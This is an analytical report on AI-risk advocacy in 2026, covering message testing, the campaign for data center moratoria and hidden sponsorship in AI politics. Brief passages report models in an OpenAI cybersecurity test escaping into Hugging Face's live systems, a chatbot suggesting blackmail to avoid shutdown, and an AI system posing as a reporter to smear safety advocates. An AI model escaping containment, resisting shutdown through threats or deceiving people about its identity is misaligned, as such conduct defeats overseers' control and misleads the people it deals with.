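The extinction argument may also score badly because campaigners explain it badly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI risks. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, found in a pilot study that 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material.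 This is weak evidence, because people often tell a researcher that they have learned something, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people cannot understand the subject.

In July and August 2026, the polling firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a script, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. It found a way to make AI catastrophe more believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) names no client, but the firm was looking for a persuasive case for "safety guardrails," so whoever paid presumably wanted regulation.

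The first script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident at OpenAI. McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity test escaped their controlled environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious added the incident to its second script and reports a sizable effect. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. Still, the result fits the explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues gave for *The Day After*, that people take a danger seriously once something like it has happened.

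The script that worked began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then covered the incident, and ended with a plain statement that AI might threaten humanity on its own. This is selective emphasis, but listeners heard about the larger fear without having to ask. In the first round, participants had supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a way to shut AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies may therefore have little to gain from hiding its fear of extinction, at least with audiences like these.

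Campaigners have not settled on one approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) found that some videos backed by AI safety groups leave out the direst forecasts and talk about how fast the technology is improving. But the British nonprofit ControlAI has worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You," and one of its paid collaborations drew 1.6 million views. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone, launched an advertising campaign that leads with that warning. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomes the effort but complains that the campaign's video never explains why AI would kill anyone.

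### Is it dishonest to test messages?

Opponents have read this research too. In late March 2026, Andrew Ng cited a large study by a UK group in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*. He doesn't name the study but credits the blog AI Panic, which criticizes AI safety campaigns. Reletter's listing of the blog's posts, *AI PANIC*, includes one on a study called "Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?" The study Ng cited is almost certainly Social Change Lab's trial.

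Ng writes that he respects the "intellectual honesty" of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because the extinction argument has failed to persuade. He grants that these subjects deserve serious attention, as do jobs and children. But when someone raises them, he now asks whether that person holds a consistent position or is saying whatever might sway the public at the moment.

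His suspicion is reasonable up to a point. A group that doesn't care which argument it uses will always pick the one that scores best, so listeners have some reason to doubt a group's sincerity when it adopts the winning argument just after a survey. But a sincere group with four worries would also lead with the one its audience shares. The survey shows that campaigners wanted to know what works, which doesn't prove that they disbelieve what they then say.

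Advocates of all kinds test which arguments move the public. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* gives tested advice to people who want AI to reduce bias and serve marginalised communities, and few people would call that a conspiracy. People also hold several concerns at once. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has, if anything, more reason than most to worry about what a chatbot tells a teenager. Ng himself is alarmed by AI-enabled warfare and also wants AI to develop faster.

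Giving up the substitute arguments would not end the accusations either. An earlier article on the blog AI Panic, as summarised in the newsletter Ben's Bites, attacked two groups for surveying people to find which stories best convinced them that AI would cause extinction. The blog called this manipulation, even though the groups were testing ways to express their real fear.

Testing messages tempts people to exaggerate, even when they are open about their aims. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about a video that had flopped. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video drew 10 million views, a figure that doesn't measure whether the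 new title exaggerated.

### What people say and what they do

Picking a message from a list of four takes only seconds. Social Change Lab asked more of its participants by offering them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. But a later trial by the same lab shows that greater willingness to act doesn't always lead to action. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five arguments on about 3,500 British adults. Three made people more willing to act, but only one, the argument that protest works, changed what they did. It raised the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points.

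A strong reaction may also fail to change what people do. Polanco (2026), in *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy*, followed people who had seen a single video or article about farmed animals. The material affected them emotionally but did not change their behaviour, and some of it backfired with audiences that usually sympathise. Trippenbach and colleagues questioned each person only once, over two days in October, so they can't say whether the reactions lasted.

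Their respondents also didn't know that the people asking mainly wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Some parents who already wanted independent audits might not mind finding out. Others might wonder what else the group had left out. Ng has already told his readers to look for this kind of motive, so a campaign that uses the winning message can't assume its audience will be as unsuspecting as the people in the survey.

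## AI risk advocates and the campaign against data centers

In Social Change Lab's British trial, the argument about environmental harm made people more willing to act than any other argument about AI. In the United States, a large movement already opposes data centers over electricity bills, water and land. Since late 2025, people who fear an AI catastrophe have argued about whether to join it. They have to answer two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a data center moratorium would make a catastrophe less likely, and whether a group that supports a moratorium in that hope should do so without disclosing its reason.

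### How the opposition grew

In September 2025, 43 percent of Americans favoured having a data center nearby and 42 percent opposed it, according to hi-tech.ua's *Record opposition*. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed. Both figures come from polls for Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, which surveyed 4,118 registered voters in May. Its August poll found 75 percent opposed and more than 60 percent strongly opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

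The Washington Times (2026) reported that Gallup got a similar result, with seven in ten adults opposed and 27 percent in favour. But Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a poll by Milltown in which 34 percent opposed a data center near home and 38 percent supported one. More than a quarter of Milltown's respondents took neither side, while hardly any of Gallup's did, probably because Milltown's poll made it easier to give a neutral answer. Some of the opposition may therefore be weakly held, although 48 percent of Gallup's respondents said they were strongly opposed.

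Opponents have stopped data center projects. Caltech cites a Heatmap count of 25 closures in 2025, up from six in 2024. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a broader CNBC count of 48 projects, worth more than $150 billion, blocked or delayed in 2025. Iceotope's *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands* reports more than 75 projects canceled in part of 2026, but Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so it is not an ideal source.

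By July 2026, at least 100 localities had approved data center moratoria, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then ordered a one-year halt to environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts. Foundation for American Innovation's *New York Just Banned Data Centers. Now What?* (2026) quotes her as citing utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers. The halt had little effect on the industry because the state had almost no data centers (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). As of October, she had not signed a broader bill that the legislature had passed, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center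 Moratorium*.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) counts 40 results against development and one in favour. Some of the votes were advisory, and no state voted on a statewide ban. Residents' petitions, rather than councils, put most of the measures on the ballot. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction as the voters' main concerns.

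Candidates who had criticised data centers also won. Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium during her campaign (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) calls the backlash "a crucial element" in the Democrats' victories. But it also argues that AI stocks had been falling before the election because investors doubted that revenue would match the spending. If that is right, construction may slow whatever voters and councils decide.

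### What the moratorium bill would do

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt data center construction nationwide. The first finding in Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Of the ten examples that follow, six are wholly or partly about lost jobs. The ninth is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out." The tenth, about a huge data center in Louisiana, is the only one that mentions electricity, and none mentions water. The second finding lists calls to slow AI down, including the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

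Nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed laws that met three conditions:

- The government would have to approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they do not threaten "the future of humanity."
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labour.

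The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

Sanders's bill is about more than local harm, judging by the cooling-system test from the county example. Even if every data center ran on clean power and used hardly any water, the bill would still ban construction until Congress passed a safety law. Its ban on chip exports would also do nothing for someone who cared only about an aquifer in Georgia. The text is good evidence that the sponsors want to restrain AI itself, but also that they have other aims, since using union labour on building sites does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

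### Did the sponsors play down safety?

Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, accepted in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Sanders sincerely feared AI, but took the order of topics in his public statement as a sign that the bill's "real center of gravity" was opposition to local construction. Purser noted that the statement covered the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and AI safety last.

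A commenter objected that Purser had relied on a statement from February, before Sanders added the export controls. In March, by contrast, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) described the bill in its first sentence as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." Ocasio-Cortez's remarks in the announcement start with surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills, but end with the "existential harm" AI poses to society. Purser replied that the choice of the February statement was deliberate, because it showed which arguments Sanders thought would appeal to the public, and that the bill's conditions emphasised labour and resources just as heavily.

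The commenter is right about the March announcement, and Purser is right that the bill tries to do much more than address safety. But neither showed that Sanders had hidden anything, since he mentioned the danger from AI in both statements. At most, he was selective in what he emphasized. If anything, he became more explicit about the danger over time. When he first called for a moratorium in December 2025, he talked about giving democracy "a chance to catch up" and sharing AI's benefits beyond the richest 1 percent, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). In a video shortly before he introduced the bill, he warned that humans could lose control of the planet, though he talked about jobs, democracy and children first.

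Another Asterisk reader defended the mixture as coalition building, arguing that people who worry about jobs or the environment might listen to a warning about AI from someone who took their concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, which unites property developers, young renters and socialists, some of whom detest one another.

But many supporters of a moratorium may not have heard the warning. In Heatmap's May poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans backed a national halt to construction. Someone who wants cheaper electricity could easily say yes without knowing that the bill would keep the halt in place until the government starts approving AI products. The sponsors have published their reasons, but a group that recruits such people to support the bill would still need to explain those reasons to them.

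### Would a moratorium make a catastrophe less likely?

Many people who share Sanders's fear think his proposal would fail. Alexander Berger, who runs the funder Coefficient Giving, called it "such a bad idea" because companies would build about the same capacity elsewhere, weakening the United States. Purser points to Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

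Supporters of a national moratorium also expect local ones to push construction elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The two sides disagree about whether a national moratorium would also displace construction.

Local opponents also tend to defeat the projects that matter least. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, observe that campaigns do best against speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have gone ahead. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled and the project went ahead.

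According to Masley, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that if one state banned data centers for a year, it would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, or roughly a thousandth of a year. Masley doesn't include the derivation, so readers can't check the assumptions behind the estimate. If all fifty states passed such a ban and the delays simply added up, the total would be 250 to 500 hours, or about 10 to 21 days.

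The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers anywhere else, which Masley calls unrealistic, so the actual delay from a single state's ban could be even shorter. But adding up the delays from each state may understate the effect of a long national halt, because a growing shortage of computing power could slow research more each year.

One participant in an online discussion of Sanders's announcement used a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a much more drastic stop. If computing power grows as expected, the model predicts that AI will automate coding in 2030. That date moves to 2039 if the computing power for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, but only to March 2031 if growth stops two years later. The results depend heavily on the modeller's guesses, and no American moratorium would stop growth everywhere. Still, they suggest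 that Narayanan's estimate for one state is a poor guide to the effect of a lasting international halt.

The effect of a ban also depends on which data centers it covers. Masley argues that the most dangerous abilities appear mainly when companies train their most advanced models, at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one of those sites. Most bans would instead make AI slower and more expensive to use. The public would then have less experience of what AI can do, while companies kept making it more powerful.

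Masley adds that regulators can monitor a few enormous sites more easily than many small ones. *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, predicts that a federal moratorium would lead companies to build more small data centers. Senator Sanders's bill partly addresses this by covering any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," whatever its power capacity, though it does not define "at scale."

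#### Attention spent on buildings

Even a harmless moratorium could make better laws harder to pass. Masley fears that voters would consider a candidate who wants to ban data centers tougher than one who wants to regulate AI companies to prevent catastrophes. A politician who had passed a moratorium could claim to have dealt with AI, and a later bill on the models themselves might look unnecessary. Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI companies would rather argue about construction than about how people use their products.

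The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose by 12 percentage points in four months, to 61 percent of adults. Over the same period, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. The backlash had neither satisfied the public's wish for regulation, as Masley fears it might, nor strengthened it. He may still be right about legislators, who have less time than poll respondents do.

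Masley is unsure about all this, and he makes one exception. He thinks a national moratorium might be good policy if it had strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. Senator Sanders's bill is fairly close to this, although it makes exports depend on other countries' labour and environmental laws as well as their AI safety laws. Purser treats it as a messaging bill, one that matters mainly for its influence on the debate. The kind of moratorium most likely to reduce the danger is thus also much harder to pass than a county ban.

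### The case for joining

The forum writer who imagined slipping an AI clause into a county ban also argued that people worried about AI might do better as allies of data center opponents, who were already numerous and angry, than by praising data centers while trying to persuade those opponents to support technical regulation. Supporters of AI regulation had been working hard to elect Alex Bores to Congress from New York, but even if he won, he would be in the minority party for two years. A ballot measure could put a question about advanced AI to voters across a whole state, even if it lost.

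Holly Elmore of the campaign group Pause AI answered Berger more bluntly. She argued that anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone should be happy that a senator wants to stop people from building it. Her argument supports joining the campaign against data centers without hiding any motives.

Some people have also considered using ordinary planning tools, such as zoning rules and permit appeals. In another online exchange, one person suggested learning from homeowners who block new housing. Someone else replied that housing shortages push out the poorest buyers first, while AI companies are among the world's richest buyers and can put a data center almost anywhere. The outcome in Saline supports that reply. The tactic could also leave sincere objectors with a weaker law, as California's exemptions from environmental review did.

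Whether AI risk advocates and data center opponents are natural allies depends on why the opponents object. According to Masley, very few respondents gave a reason connected with AI safety when Heatmap let them explain their opposition in their own words. Living near a data center doesn't fully explain the opposition either, since only 8 percent of opponents in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home.

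People may fear AI without connecting that fear to data centers. In a Searchlight Institute poll reported by Transformer, 32 percent of respondents put "we will lose control to AI" among their top three concerns about it, while only 11 percent chose its use of electricity and water. A campaigner who mentions loss of control at a meeting about electricity bills may therefore be raising a worry that many people in the room already have. If so, being open about that concern would hurt the campaigner less than expected, though nobody seems to have tested this at a public meeting.

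### The risk of becoming one party's cause

In a March 2026 forum post, one writer worried that the moratorium would tie AI safety to one party. The writer approved of how Sanders had described the danger, but thought most people would still see a ban on data centers as an environmental measure. Opponents could then dismiss later safety proposals as left-wing populism in disguise. The writer wanted the bill to make the idea of a pause respectable and then fail to pass.

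Voters had not divided that way by late 2026. More than half of Republicans backed a national halt in Heatmap's May poll. Residents of conservative Montgomery County, Missouri, had sued to stop an Amazon data center. In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections, pending a state audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

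Politicians are more divided than voters. Democrats in Texas campaigned on the issue from the top of the ballot to the bottom, and President Trump blamed the November stock market crash on their party's victories. Moratoria also have critics on the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls the idea a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably make wealth more concentrated. But a group that wants Republican votes for a safety law next year would be unwise to assume that Congress will share the public's agreement about data centers. It could support a local measure without endorsing a candidate, which the experiments on park rangers suggest would be safer for its reputation.

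### Credibility and undisclosed reasons

Masley's strongest objection to bad arguments is that they damage the credibility of people who warn of an AI catastrophe, which has little to do with how much a moratorium would slow AI. These people are asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction. If they exaggerate how much water a data center uses, which anyone can check, listeners will reasonably wonder whether they are exaggerating about extinction too. Masley also expects careless arguments to attract people who reason carelessly, a serious problem for a movement that has to make difficult judgements about the future.

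This is a case against using false figures. A group that opposes a data center with accurate figures still has to decide whether to disclose its interest in AI. For a local ban, it is hard to see what the group would gain by hiding that interest. Narayanan estimates that even a statewide ban would cause a delay of only hours, and residents won 40 of 41 votes in November mostly through their own efforts. An outside group that hid its motive would also give developers something to expose, when pro-AI groups are already blaming foreign influence for the opposition.

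Advocates would gain even less from hiding their concern about AI risk when supporting the national bill, because its sponsors have already stated the danger from AI in public. A group that publicly supported the bill only as a way to lower electricity costs would be concealing a reason that appears in the bill's first finding.

A lasting national halt might reduce the danger enough to make secrecy easier to defend. But nobody has shown that secrecy would help pass one, and the bill's sponsors evidently thought talking about the safety of humanity would help them.

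Advocates can also lose trust by being open about their allies' mistakes. In December 2025 the journalist Karen Hao corrected figures on water use after a dispute in which Masley was one of the main critics. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, then said he would nominate Masley as the AI industry's "MVP for the last month." Masley wants the public to take the dangers of AI more seriously, but his work pleased an official in an administration that was trying to speed up AI development. Campaigners against data centers who saw the remark had an obvious reason to distrust him, even though the correction was accurate.

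### Have AI safety groups spread false figures?

Masley says he knows of no AI safety group spreading false figures, and no published example seems to contradict him. He admits, though, that people in his community can fool themselves.

The evidence from the moratorium debate mostly supports him. The bill requires reports on water use but makes no claim about how much water data centers consume, and the March announcement does not mention water. Elmore's defence of a moratorium was about extinction. Emphasis on water is easier to find among environmental campaigners. Food and Water Action's *The People Have Spoken*, for example, attacks data centers for "their exorbitant use of water and energy." That is an opinion rather than a false statistic, and the group has an obvious interest in water.

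AI safety groups are probably more tempted to leave an ally's false claim uncorrected than to invent one. The forum writer who wanted to join the opposition noted that many people think data centers are about to take all their energy and water, and proposed an alliance without suggesting that anyone correct this belief. Masley says that most AI safety groups he knows will patiently explain what is wrong with the water claims if someone asks. But residents who believe a false figure are unlikely to ask about it, so a group that shares a platform with them would have to raise the subject itself.

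## Hidden sponsors and accusations of hidden motives in AI politics

The best-documented hidden sponsor in AI politics is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In early 2026 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups for endorsements, and several of them did not realise that OpenAI was funding the coalition. AI risk groups have also been accused of hiding their sponsors, but on much thinner evidence.

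### OpenAI's child safety coalition

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures, but in January 2026 they merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They announced jointly that the measure would make companies check users' ages, give parents more control and ban advertising aimed at children (Common Sense Media, 2026).

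OpenAI's role was public. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company was drawn to Common Sense Media as a partner because voters, lawmakers and parents trusted the charity. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state, lists a committee whose name begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI" and also includes a second sponsor. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, signed the form on January 22.

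According to a San Francisco Standard investigation, as retold in a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN, the coalition's February emails to the groups it approached described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the fine print. The coalition's homepage and member list did not mention OpenAI. A local television station reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the two had started out separately, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

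The newspaper found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, and that at least two groups had left after learning of the financial ties. In Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading," but did not call them lies. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, declined to join once he learned who was behind the coalition. Wilkins quotes him in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* as saying that OpenAI should not write its own rules on children.

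Golin objected to the sponsor, so a franker email would only have lost his support sooner. The unnamed leader objected to the emails and might have joined an openly sponsored coalition. Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* quotes the newspaper as calling the list of priorities that members endorsed in March "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Because the list's content was not in much dispute, the case is a better test of concealment than Proposition 188, whose backers also misdescribed what it would do. Losing at least two members hurt the coalition, but it doesn't show how the others reacted.

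The ballot measure's backers had already put it on hold in February, before the exposure. They did so after Common Sense Media met groups that opposed it, and turned to negotiating with the state legislature. In March a coalition of child safety and technology policy groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Seven families had by then sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers. Anyone who had read the measure and the news could have made these objections.

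OpenAI also kept its access to legislators. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how O'Leary and several other AI companies worked with the legislators who wrote a new bill, through some heated negotiations. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, and he signed it in September. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose death had featured in message tests. It requires age verification and parental controls, as the measure would have. It also makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent several kinds of harm, so critics of the measure got some of what they wanted. The legislators knew whom O'Leary worked for, so they could bargain with her over the text without having to trust the coalition.

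### Super PACs and their nonprofits

Much larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but nonprofits that campaign on issues usually don't have to name theirs publicly. A super PAC that takes money from such a nonprofit only has to name the nonprofit.

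The two dominant networks in AI politics were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each has an allied nonprofit.

| Group | Type | Main known funders | Must it name donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC network | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each) and Ron Conway; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Yes |
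| Build American AI | Nonprofit | Unclear; its director named OpenAI, which denies it | Usually not |
| Public First | Super PAC network | Donors include Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Yes |
| Public First Action | Nonprofit | Anthropic (millions of dollars) | Usually not |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action and stipulated that the group could not spend them on elections. The condition is less strict than it sounds, because the gifts could free the group's other money for elections. But a voter who suspected that Anthropic was paying for a campaign to regulate AI could have confirmed it on the company's website. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on the campaign the group launched in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards.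 Public First Action was open about the subject of that campaign too.

Disclosure covers spending as well as donations, and Leading the Future faces a complaint about its spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke FEC rules. If those companies passed the money on, the public can see the donors but not the final recipients.

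#### What the advertisements were about

Naming a donor in a filing doesn't tell viewers why the donor wants a candidate to lose. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Lehane helped to organise an earlier super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, whose attacks on candidates never mentioned cryptocurrency. Josh Vlasto, who was the main spokesperson for that super PAC's network, is now one of the two leaders of Leading the Future.

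The biggest fight of 2026 was over Alex Bores, who had co-written a New York AI safety law and was running for Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. At least one ad against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Leading the Future's donors objected to his views on AI, so this was instrumental advocacy aimed at a candidate instead of a policy. Even if the ad was accurate about his job, it could leave voters unaware of why its sponsors were paying to broadcast it.

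Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores thought the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI. Reporters wrote about the money so often that anyone who followed the race knew the motive behind it.

The network struggled after that. In the general election it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." It also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored an "AI Kill Switch Act," which seems inconsistent with its stated aims. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the network had raised nothing in the third quarter. Conway regretted his donation, and Brockman had pulled a further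 $25 million after OpenAI staff objected.

Those losses are evidence about a known sponsor with an unpopular cause. Conway's and Brockman's donations were public, and Hashim and Irwin mostly blame the network for opposing regulation that voters wanted. The candidates Public First backed didn't do obviously better, since most of the Republicans either side backed in close races lost.

OpenAI has tried to distance itself from Leading the Future, saying that Brockman gives in a personal capacity and that the company neither funds nor directs the network. But Lehane took part in the talks that led to the network, and Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, says congressional offices routinely describe its wishes as OpenAI's. If he is right, OpenAI is suffering much of the reputational damage that a sponsor would, even though it has not publicly accepted that role.

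#### Paid influencers and invented people

Build American AI has done more to hide its sponsorship. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency had offered her money to promote the group's message about the danger of Chinese AI. Influencers could earn $5,000 for a TikTok video. An agency employee said the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email the campaign group received in February from "Michael Chen," an AI system presented as a reporter working on a story about anti-AI radicalism. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry, traced the website behind "Chen" to a contractor that Build American AI was paying. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended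 the contract.

Johnston and Lorenz also connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that appeared to be enemies, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer." The second posed as an extreme opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats the link as established, but the group campaigns against big technology companies. If the connection is sound, the second account was designed to make readers blame its threats on AI risk campaigners, and so distrust people who had hidden nothing.

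Similar wording alone is weaker evidence of a hidden sponsor. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The similarities suggest that somebody coordinated the posts, but they don't show who did or whether anyone was paid.

### Accusations against AI risk groups

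#### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics suspected that the fellows were steering Congress to focus on speculative dangers and to adopt rules that would suit leading AI companies with ties to the funder.

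Open Philanthropy had published its grants to Horizon and had written for years about its fear of an AI catastrophe. The offices that hired the fellows knew they came from Horizon and could look up its funders. Outside bodies, including scientific societies, have also long paid for fellows in Congress. But few people outside Washington knew about the arrangement, and a constituent who wrote to a senator about AI would not have guessed who paid the adviser drafting the reply. It is debatable whether the fellows should have disclosed their funding to everyone they dealt with.

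Horizon kept placing fellows in Congress after the article, but the article gave critics a lasting story about billionaires and hidden networks. In 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer was still describing how donors' money had created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government.

#### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also accused its critics of hiding their sponsors. After Elon Musk sued over its move away from nonprofit control, several advocacy groups also opposed the move, and one, Encode, filed a brief supporting his case. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders for documents or testimony, to Encode and six other nonprofits. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the overlap between the groups' opposition and Musk's had "raised transparency questions about who was funding them," according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

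The question was reasonable, because the groups were taking sides in a dispute worth billions of dollars and the law did not require them to name their donors. They denied any ties to Musk or to Meta, another competitor, and nobody seems to have published evidence that Musk or Meta's owner was directing them. One of OpenAI's clues, embarrassingly, was that the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports the elderly owners' explanation for the name, which is that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

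Ann O'Leary, the executive who spoke for OpenAI in that dispute, complained that the nonprofits would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who was funding them. In January 2026 she signed the form for the child safety coalition whose website left out its funder. OpenAI had met its legal duty to disclose, and it could not show that the nonprofits had failed to meet theirs, but it had asked them for more than the law required. The coalition's emails fail Mahon's test of what the speaker would want to know as the listener, because O'Leary's complaint shows that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the nonprofits.

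The subpoenas were a burden even for groups with nothing to hide, because a small nonprofit still has to find a lawyer and search its files.

#### Paid training for creators

AI risk groups pay online creators too. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, required fellows to devote 60 percent of their output during that time to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects by creators and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show that drew 1.8 million views.

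The institute advertises its programme on a public application form, and Green confirmed that ControlAI had paid. He also said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, so the money evidently didn't buy his agreement. The arrangement clearly differs from that of an agency that wants to change opinion without viewers noticing. But someone watching a fellow's video about automation might not know that a programme required most of that month's videos to be about AI. The quota is public because a newspaper wrote about it, and a line disclosing it under each video would reach more of the people it concerns.

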